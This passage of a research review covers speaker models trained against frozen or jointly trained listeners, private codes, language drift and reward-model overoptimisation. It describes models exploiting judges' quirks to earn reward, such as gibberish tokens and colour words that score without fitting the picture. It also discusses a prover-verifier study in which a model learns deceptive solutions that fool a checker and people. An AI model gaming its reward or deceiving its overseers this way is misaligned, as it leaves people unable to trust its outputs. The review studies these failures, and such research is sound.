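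Wang and colleagues also tried an alternative that took less compute and used only one listener. They switched off a random share of its units, recorded its probabilities, repeated this up to 30 times with different units and averaged the results. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, improved neither the listener's calibration nor the speaker's success with held-out listeners. Raising the share of units switched off from 10% to 20% or 30% made no difference.

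They don't explain why dropout failed. One plausible reason is that every version shares the same trained weights and arbitrary representations of unused tokens, so the versions tend to make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, suggest that methods like dropout may underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where different versions of a model can all extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

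### What the ensemble leaves unsolved

Even with 30 listeners, about half of the speaker's tokens were not from the captions' vocabulary. Many messages repeated words. The token measure also doesn't account for whether a message fits its target, so "red green shape" would count as fully within the vocabulary when describing a red shape.

A second measure gives only weak evidence that the ensemble brought the speaker's meanings closer to the captions. The researchers mapped words to points in a space, with related words close together, then added up the points for each message and measured the distance to the caption. The average distance was 13.0 for the speaker trained with one listener, 10.4 for the one trained with 30 and 9.2 for the small-vocabulary speaker, with spreads of roughly 2 to 4. When they used only the first word of each message to reduce the effect of repetition, the ensemble-trained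 speaker was barely closer than the single-listener one (8.5 against 8.7).

The ensemble also learned from more data in total than the single listener. Training one listener on all of that data would show how much of the gain came from disagreement among the ensemble's members. Disagreement is still the more likely explanation, because more ShapeWorld captions would probably teach a listener little about tokens that appear in none of them.

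Averaging may not be the best way to combine the listeners. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that a model can still exploit an average if one judge overrates an answer by enough. They compared averaging with two more cautious rules for groups of five reward models. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

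$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

Here $R_i$ is the score from judge $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the judges' training examples, then chose the answer with the highest combined score from up to 12,500 candidates. Averaging the scores eventually selected worse answers, but the two cautious rules did not. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules still needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline.

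A listener's probability can't exceed 1, so a single listener in a group of 30 can't raise the average as far as a single reward model can. Taking the lowest probability instead of the average would still be stricter, because the string would have to fool all 30 listeners. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score generally worked less well than their other ways of combining reward models.

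No rule for combining reward models' scores helps when all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant with a group of five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained language model. All five had learned to give lists higher scores, and about half of the assistant's answers ended up as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data.

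The same study shows that held-out reward models can share the training judge's errors. Reward models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary data often disagreed about optimised answers. The answers the training judge scored highest got higher scores from reward models built on the same pretrained model as that judge than from reward models built on a different one. Wang and colleagues' held-out listeners have the same architecture as the training listeners and were trained on the same kind of captions. Their 36% is strong evidence of a private code, but the closing of the gap with 30 listeners is weaker evidence that people, who were not tested, would understand the messages.

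### An earlier speaker that did better

White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, had already trained speakers with a frozen listener and obtained much better results. They used ShapeWorld with the 15-word vocabulary and a second game, Colors, in which people had described one of three colour patches. The Colors descriptions contained about 1,400 different words in total.

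The researchers split the training data into thirds: one to train the speaker's own listener, one to train a validation listener used to decide when to stop training the speaker, and one to train the evaluation listeners used for the final scores. On new Colors games, the speaker succeeded 94% of the time with an evaluation listener, compared with 67% for a plain captioner that ignored the distractors.

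So a frozen listener doesn't always lead to a code that only it understands. The 1,400 words came from people's own descriptions, so the listener had probably seen examples of nearly all of them. Whether a listener has seen examples of each word may matter more than vocabulary size. White and colleagues also penalised long messages and stopped training when success with the validation listener peaked. Wang and colleagues had no length penalty in their loss and trained for a fixed 100 passes through the data. These differences could explain part of the contrast on Colors.

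In Colors, the neural listener did better with the speaker's messages than with human descriptions, which may mean that the messages were clearer or that they suited neural listeners in particular. A language model trained on human descriptions also assigned these messages a lower probability per word than those of the other speakers. White and colleagues say it's unclear whether this language is creative but acceptable or would confuse people. The high score with an evaluation listener makes overfitting to one listener unlikely, but the speaker could still have overfitted to errors that such listeners share.

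In their comparison of learning signals, a speaker with the same architecture but trained only on hits and misses did no better than the plain captioner on ShapeWorld and failed to learn Colors at all. The listener's gradient gives word-by-word detail that helps a speaker find good descriptions, but with a large vocabulary it can lead the speaker to nonsense just as efficiently.

### What happens when a model optimises against a fixed judge

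When a language model is optimised against a fixed judge, its exploitation of the judge follows a fairly regular course. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict this "gold" model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. This let them track both the smaller model's score and the gold score, which they treated as the true one.

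Write $d$ for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from. The true gain $R$ followed one of two formulas, depending on the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge and the method. The reinforcement learning (RL) formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

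In both formulas, the true score rises and then falls. For best-of-$n$, it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The small judge's score keeps rising well past the peak in the true score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

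Larger judges and more training data made the decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the judges learned almost nothing. A KL penalty mainly stopped the optimisation earlier and did not improve the true score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to ordinary noise in the judge's scores, which makes the true gain smaller than the gain in those scores. They link $\beta$ mostly to answers outside the judge's training range, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops being true. "Vex vex oro" is an extreme case of the second problem.

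Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, though a quadratic curve fits about equally well. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions by training on scores from a judge that grades answers against a list of criteria. On a separate set of harder medical questions, its true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the judge's score rose to 72%.

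Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a model can safely optimise against a judge trained on $M$ comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model. Allowing more divergence without more comparisons therefore stops helping. More comparisons help only slowly: by this formula, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases the possible gain by about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller judges, this dependence on $M$ fitted well, though $\log M$ without the square root sometimes fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual training of the model to future work.

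Retraining the judge on fresh labels is the obvious way to correct its errors. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the constants stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. If the model covers distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new judge for each, its true gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

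Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, $\beta d \log 2$, so each equal improvement requires more retraining than the last. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues that likewise finds that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains.

The general pattern probably carries over to listeners better than the numbers do. A speaker that starts as a captioner and trains against a fixed listener resembles the models in these studies. Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers of this kind, and their results fit the early part of the curve, since success with people rose by less than success with the fixed listener. But a listener's probability can't exceed 1, so the speaker gains less and less from further search, whereas a reward model's score often has no such limit. And for a speaker that starts from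 random weights, like those of Wang and colleagues, distance from the starting point doesn't measure distance from English. None of these studies traces the whole curve for a listener, with people supplying the true score.

### One-sided and two-sided codes

The large-vocabulary speakers had private codes by the usual test, even though their listeners had learned nothing from them. A private code can therefore be *one-sided*, where only the speaker adapts, to errors the listener already makes. In a *two-sided* code, or pact, the listener also learns a new interpretation from the speaker's messages. Agents in the translation game seemed to form a pact when they came to use "punk" for "child", but the listener might already have tended to interpret the word that way.

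A researcher can tell the two apart by saving a copy of the listener before the speaker starts training and later pairing that copy with the trained speaker.

| Listener paired with the finished speaker | One-sided code | Two-sided code |
|---|---|---|
| Training listener at the end | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Copy saved before the speaker's training | Succeeds | Fails |
| Separately trained listener | Fails unless it shares the errors | Fails |
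| Person | Fails | Fails |

Write $A_{\text{end}}$, $A_{\text{start}}$ and $A_{\text{people}}$ for the speaker's success with the final listener, the saved copy and people. The gap between the training listener and people then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{end}} - A_{\text{people}} = (A_{\text{end}} - A_{\text{start}}) + (A_{\text{start}} - A_{\text{people}}).$$

The difference $A_{\text{end}} - A_{\text{start}}$ reflects what the listener learned during the game, and $A_{\text{start}} - A_{\text{people}}$ reflects how much better the original listener understood these messages than people do. With a frozen listener, the first difference is zero. If a held-out listener stands in for people, the entire 58-point gap in Wang and colleagues' large-vocabulary games (94% against 36%) is therefore one-sided.

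Some of what a joint listener learns may be useful with any speaker. The listeners in the translation game, for example, also got better at translating human captions. Testing both copies of the listener on human messages would show how much of $A_{\text{end}} - A_{\text{start}}$ comes from such general improvement.

Many codes may begin as errors the listener already makes and grow stronger as it trains with the speaker. Suppose a listener initially gives the target a probability of 0.40 after some odd string, slightly above chance. The speaker starts to use the string because it sometimes works, the listener learns from those rounds, and the probability soon rises to 0.99. Testing copies of the listener saved at regular intervals would show when it began to associate the string with the target and how much of that association came from training with the speaker.

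Another test is to freeze a joint listener halfway through training and let the speaker continue. If the gap between the listener and people stops growing, the listener's learning was probably causing the growth. If the gap keeps growing, the speaker is finding errors in a listener that no longer changes. A control pair whose listener keeps learning would show how much the gap would have grown without the freeze.

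## Large pretrained models as frozen listeners

The frozen listener in Wang and colleagues' ShapeWorld games was trained on captions with only 15 different tokens, so most of the strings its speaker could send were absent from its training data. A large pretrained model has been trained on text containing nearly every common word in use, which should leave a speaker fewer meaningless strings to exploit. In studies with such listeners, speakers mostly use real words related to the target, but some start sending ungrammatical messages, and a few earn reward with words that carry no information.

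### A listener that overlooks bad grammar

Much of this work uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a text fits a picture. One half turns the picture into a vector, the other half does the same for the text, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures paired with texts, raising the scores of true pairs and lowering those of mismatched ones. This training puts little pressure on CLIP to learn grammar, because a caption with its words shuffled still mentions the right things, while the mismatched captions usually mention other things.

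Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, trained a captioner on CLIP's score. If $v_I$ is the vector for picture $I$ and $v_c$ the vector for caption $c$, the reward is

$$R(I,c) = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(v_I, v_c),\,0\big).$$

There are no distractors, so the captioner is rewarded for captions that fit the picture, not for telling pictures apart. It first learned from human captions of everyday photographs in the MS COCO collection and was then fine-tuned with REINFORCE. Other versions used CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, as the reward, or a mixture of rewards.

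| Reward after learning from human captions | BLEU | CLIP ranks the right picture first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 38.2 | 20.9% |
| CLIP score | 6.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP score and CIDEr | 37.7 | 24.4% |
| CLIP score and grammar | 16.9 | 35.8% |
| (Human captions) | | 29.5% |

With the CLIP reward alone, CLIP found the right picture from the generated captions almost twice as often as before, and more often than from human captions. The generated captions' overlap with human wording nearly disappeared, but they still made some sense. One for an airport mentions rows of parked planes, a terminal window and fog, then repeats itself and ends in "motion position area motionn". Another, for cyclists passing a restaurant, ends in "motion stance p". These are only two captions, but "motion" is an odd word for parked planes and may be there only because it raises CLIP's score.

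A CLIP model also did the retrieving, so the retrieval figures don't show whether people or other models would understand these captions. As a better check, Cho and colleagues asked five people to list the background, the objects and the relations between them in each of 1,000 pictures. Captions trained on the CLIP score contained 20.8% of people's background words, up from 11.6%, and 26.4% of their object words, up from 13.0%. Longer captions have an advantage on this measure, but the captions still seem to have gained details that people notice while losing their grammar, so the drift was largely structural.

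To teach the listener some grammar, the researchers then damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting or reordering words, and trained CLIP's text encoder, with a small extra network, to recognise the damage. The new reward was twice the CLIP score plus the estimated probability that the caption was grammatical. With this reward, the airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

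In 500 comparisons, people preferred this version's captions to the original captioner's 49.0% of the time and the original's 41.8% of the time. Cho and colleagues call the preference strong, but the 95% interval for that 7-point margin runs from about −1 to 16 points even if every judgement was independent. The margin over the CIDEr-trained captioner was larger (51.0% against 30.8%). People chose the better caption for a picture but did not have to find the picture from its caption, so the comparisons measured only preference. They also did not include the ungrammatical captions.

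The loss of grammar recurs with other captioners. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, used the CLIP reward to train captioners with three different image encoders. The captioners' final BLEU scores were 14.3, 11.4 and 10.2, and the one with the largest encoder scored lowest. With the first encoder, repeated words per caption rose from 1.5 to 11.8.

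To fix this, they collected the faulty captions and trained CLIP to prefer the human caption of the same picture, then used the retrained CLIP as the reward for a captioner. Repeated words fell to 2.7 per caption and BLEU recovered to 20.8, still well below its value of 32.8 before reward training. A listener trained jointly with the captioner would instead come to rely more on the faulty captions. Retraining CLIP this way corrects only the errors that the first captioners exploited, and a later captioner may exploit others.

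### The same listener with fluent captions

A frozen CLIP listener doesn't always ruin a captioner's English. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, had CLIP pick the target out of 100 pictures and rewarded the captioner with the logarithm of the probability that CLIP gave to the target:

$$R(c,i) = \log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{match}(c,i)}}{\sum_{i'} e^{\,\mathrm{match}(c,i')}}.$$

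Here $i$ is the target, the sum covers all 100 pictures, and $\mathrm{match}$ is CLIP's score for a caption and a picture. The main captioner was ClipCap, which passes a picture's CLIP features to the language model GPT-2. REINFORCE updated both GPT-2 and the small network that connects it to CLIP. The loss did not compare the captions with human ones or penalise departures from English.

Dessì and colleagues noticed no repetition or ungrammatical text. On MS COCO, BLEU barely changed, from 32.6 to 32.3. On Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with the descriptions from their original pages, it fell from 7.3 to 3.9. The lower score may not mean worse captions, because many of those descriptions are unhelpful. For one picture, the human text was "digital art selected for the #", while the retrained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". On MS COCO, whose captions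 this captioner hadn't learned from, retraining raised BLEU from 8.5 to 14.0.

They also had people identify targets from captions. Each of 500 targets appeared among nine similar pictures.

| Captions for Conceptual Captions pictures | People, 10 similar pictures | CLIP, 100 random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Captioner before reward training | 36.2% | 82.5% |
| Captioner after reward training | 47.6% | 94.4% |

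Training with the frozen listener clearly helped people. If people judged each of the 500 sets once per kind of caption, the 11.4-point gain has a 95% interval of about 5 to 17 points. The advantage over human captions is less certain, with an interval of about −1 to 11 points, and those captions were a weak standard.

The retrained captions' advantage over human ones was much larger for CLIP (12.8 points) than for people (4.8 points). The two tests used different sets of candidates, so the gap can't be taken as a measure of exploitation. But it fits a result on ImageCoDe, a collection of sets of ten very similar images, where CLIP picked the right image 36.2% of the time with the retrained captions and 22.3% with human ones. The retrained captions may contain cues that help CLIP more than they help people, even though they are good English and useful to both.

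It's hard to say why this captioner stayed fluent when the one trained by Cho and colleagues didn't. Dessì and colleagues attribute this to the fluency of the models they started from, but both captioners had first learned from human captions. GPT-2 had also learned from much other text, which could make its language patterns harder to change.

The form of the reward may also matter. A vague caption that fits 100 pictures equally well earns little reward when CLIP has to choose among them. But in a small test of three rewards, CLIP's success rate was almost the same with plain similarity (85.2%), hits and misses (85.3%) and log probability (86.2%). The researchers didn't report how grammatical the captions were under each reward. The simplest explanation is that their captioner changed less during training. They used a very small learning rate, and the curves that Gao and colleagues measured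 for reward models rise before they fall.

When up to ten of the distractors closely resembled the target, the captioner's BLEU on MS COCO fell from 32.3 to 29.2, while CLIP's success at identifying the target rose from 84.8% to 85.2%. On Conceptual Captions, which this captioner hadn't trained on, CLIP's success fell slightly. Dessì and colleagues suspect that the harder task led the captioner to overfit to CLIP's quirks, and suggest alternating between several listeners.

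### Training a speaker to be misunderstood

Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022), in *Know your audience*, had a speaker look for differences between two frozen listeners. They took the idea from the board game Dixit, in which players score by describing a picture so that some of the others recognise it but not all. Their speaker's reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{listener 1 is right}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{listener 2 is right}].$$

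The researchers call this "listener subtraction". Both listeners are copies of ALIGN, an image–text model similar to CLIP, and each picks one of four pictures. The first sees the original pictures, while the second sees them blurred, without colour, or cropped to the top-right quarter. A quirk that affects both listeners equally gives the speaker no reward, so the speaker has to find words that only the first listener can use.

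The speaker had about 1.7 billion weights, but training could change fewer than 0.1% of them. The trainable weights formed an adapter that turned the output of a frozen image encoder into input for a frozen language model. The adapter had first learned to caption pictures from human examples. The table shows how the messages changed, averaged over five runs.

| Pictures | What the second listener sees | Change in the messages |
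|---|---|---|
| Coloured clothing | No colour | Messages with a colour word rose from 56% to 100%, and those with a clothing word fell from 64% to 0% |
| Coloured clothing | Blurred pictures | Messages with a colour word fell from 56% to 0.4%, while correct naming of the garment hardly changed |
| Two garments, top right and bottom left | Top-right quarter | Naming of the bottom-left garment rose from 29% to 60%, and of the other fell from 31% to 14% |
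| MS COCO photographs | No colour | Messages with a colour word rose from 3% to 99% |

A speaker can learn from reward alone what one listener knows and another doesn't, and say it in ordinary words. For a coat, "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became "yellow" when the second listener couldn't see colour and "a hooded jacket" when it saw only a blur. With photographs, both listeners ended up doing worse than at the start, because a colour often fits several of the four pictures. The speaker still gained, because being understood was only half of its aim and the second listener's performance fell more.

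Singh and colleagues describe the language drift as minimal, but their check of grammar and fluency with a separate language model gave mixed results. The average log-likelihood per token fell from −4.1 to −8.4 in the blurred condition and from −4.2 to −7.1 in the cropped one. It barely changed for clothing without colour. They point out that the reference captions also score low, at −7.7 and −5.8, but a program wrote the captions for single garments, which were phrases like "red pullover". In one run with photographs, the speaker produced long, repetitive messages that scored better per token, because a language model assigns higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times.

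The speaker's language drifted further when the researchers trained more than just its adapter, even though the listeners were still frozen. Lazaridou and colleagues' results with reranking speakers also suggested that protecting the part of the speaker that produces English can matter more than freezing the listener.

The speaker also found unplanned quirks. In the game without colour, it sometimes added the word "background" to the colour, as if describing what lay behind the garment. The word doesn't identify a picture, but the second listener's accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Singh and colleagues speculate that the word drew this listener towards pictures with more black around the garment.

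The speaker failed more clearly when the researchers removed the distractors and rewarded the difference between the two listeners' match scores for the target. When the second listener was blind to colour, the speaker tended to send the same colour for every picture. A colour word evidently raised the first listener's score relative to the second's even when it was wrong, so the speaker could earn reward without looking at the picture. This strategy didn't work when the listeners had to choose among pictures. The study included no human listeners, so it's unknown how well people would understand the specialised messages.

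### A fluent reader for a weaker writer

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* uses a text-only game meant to imitate a child learning by talking to a competent adult. The speaker is T5-small, a small language model with 60 million weights, which reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener is UnifiedQA, a version of T5 already trained to answer questions from 17 datasets, which reads only the summary and answers a question about the passage. Training could change all of the speaker's weights but none of the listener's.

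The reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one, measured by a score called ROUGE-L. To stop the speaker from simply copying the passage, some versions subtract a penalty for length:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{ROUGE}(a, a^*) - \lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|}.$$

Here $a$ is the listener's answer, $a^*$ the correct one, $|s|$ the length of the summary, $|c|$ the length of the passage, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Other versions replace length with surprisal, which is high when the listener assigns the text low probability.

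Before any training, the researchers gave the listener damaged passages. Its answers got worse as they scrambled or deleted more words, so the reward favours grammatical text to some extent. But removing all the common function words, such as "the" and "of", had little effect on its answers.

The speaker's later behaviour fits that finding. Without a penalty, its reward rose, but its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. With a heavy length penalty, it wrote in a telegraphic style without function words, which the listener could apparently still use to some degree. The surprisal penalty had much less effect on style. No version improved on either a grammar checker or a standard test of grammatical knowledge.

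Speakers that started from random weights did worse. They first learned to predict text, then alternated between text prediction and the game, but their reward never rose and they soon produced nonsense. A fluent frozen listener was not enough to keep them writing English. They don't seem to have been exploiting the listener, since the nonsense earned no extra reward.

The study's claim that a fixed listener "largely prevents semantic drift" comes from its review of earlier work, and the experiments don't test that claim. They include no jointly trained listener for comparison, no second listener, and no measure of whether the summaries were true to the passage. Training also lasted only 240 steps, which gave the speaker little time to find weaknesses in the listener.

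### Captions, prompts and explanations for a language model

A reward based on answering questions can be stricter than a score from a model like CLIP. In *CapRL* (2025), a captioner describes a picture to a separate language model that can't see it, and is rewarded for that model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the picture. The researchers kept only questions that can't be answered without the picture. For a question about the frisbee's colour, the caption has to contain something like "red frisbee", and an extra "motion" at the end won't help. *CapRL* reports that captioners trained on reward models tend to exploit them by writing too much or too little. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the question-based reward to video.

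A caption in broken English could still pass this test, as the telegraphic summaries suggest. *Visionary-R1* (2025) also rewards captions from which a language model can answer a question, but its reader is the language component of the model that writes the captions. The reader's weights change during training, so writer and reader could come to share conventions that a separate model lacks. The two designs aren't a controlled comparison, because they also differ in their models, their data and the purpose of the captions.

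A speaker can learn to send gibberish even when its listener is a broadly pretrained model. In *RLPrompt* (2022), Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts that make a frozen language model perform a task well. In language-game terms, the small network is the speaker and the frozen model is the listener. The best prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish, and many of them still worked with other language models.

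That transfer makes held-out listeners a less reliable test. In Wang and colleagues' games, a second listener revealed that the messages were nonsense, but a gibberish prompt that works on several language models would pass the same test even though a person couldn't read it.

Explanations are a harder case than captions because the reader has to judge whether an argument is right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model can check. In each round, the small model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. One version of the large model then learns to write correct solutions that the small model accepts, and another learns to write incorrect ones that fool it. The deceptive solutions become training examples for the next small model.

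As training went on, people working under a time limit got better at checking the helpful model's solutions, which is good evidence that writing for a weaker reader can help people too. They got worse at checking the deceptive model's solutions, which shows that errors that mislead the small model can also mislead people. Unlike a joint listener in a language game, the small model is trained on whether a solution is correct, not on whether it accepts what the writer intended. Its training therefore pushes it to reject misleading solutions rather than learn to accept them.

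*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, in which a model has to predict the answer from its own written reasoning without seeing the question again. The reasoning also became more useful to other language models, so it wasn't entirely private. But this doesn't show that people could understand it, since the gibberish prompts passed a similar test.

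### Language models that learn together

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes recent work in which collaborating language models are trained together and adapt their weights to one another. Its own experiments are a search for better ways to organise several copies of a frozen model, so they don't show how joint training affects language.

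*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports some failures in a game where crew members talk to one another to find out which player is an impostor. When the constraint that kept the models close to natural language was too weak, they began to send random tokens after a few rounds of training. Their play stopped improving, so these tokens weren't a successful private code. In other runs, the players adopted a convention of sending blank lines instead of speaking. The researchers fixed one of the failures by freezing one crew member so that it wouldn't follow the others' changes in strategy. This practical fix can't show how much of the drift came from the models adapting to each other.

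A frozen copy of a language model can also replace a person as the listener. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) trains LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, as a speaker, using the choices of either human listeners or another LLaVA-1.5. If the listener picks the wrong object, the message is used in training as a better description of that object than of the intended one. This is sensible when the listener is a person, but when it is a model, the speaker could learn the listener's misreadings as if they were correct usage.

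In image captioning, *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* also trains the speaker and listener together on a single objective, and finds the training stable. But a steady loss doesn't show whether an outsider would understand the captions.

Sullivan and Koller prove that, for reasoning models, limiting language drift lowers expected reward. They cite a reward-trained model whose developers added a penalty for leaving the intended language, which made its reasoning easier to read but reduced its performance. Similarly, adding grammar to the CLIP reward lowered CLIP's success in finding the picture from 42.5% to 35.8%. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, however, judges of English improved the German as well, so in practice a constraint can also help training find a better solution.

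No published study seems to have trained the same pair of large language models twice, once with the listener frozen and once with it learning, and then tested the messages on people.
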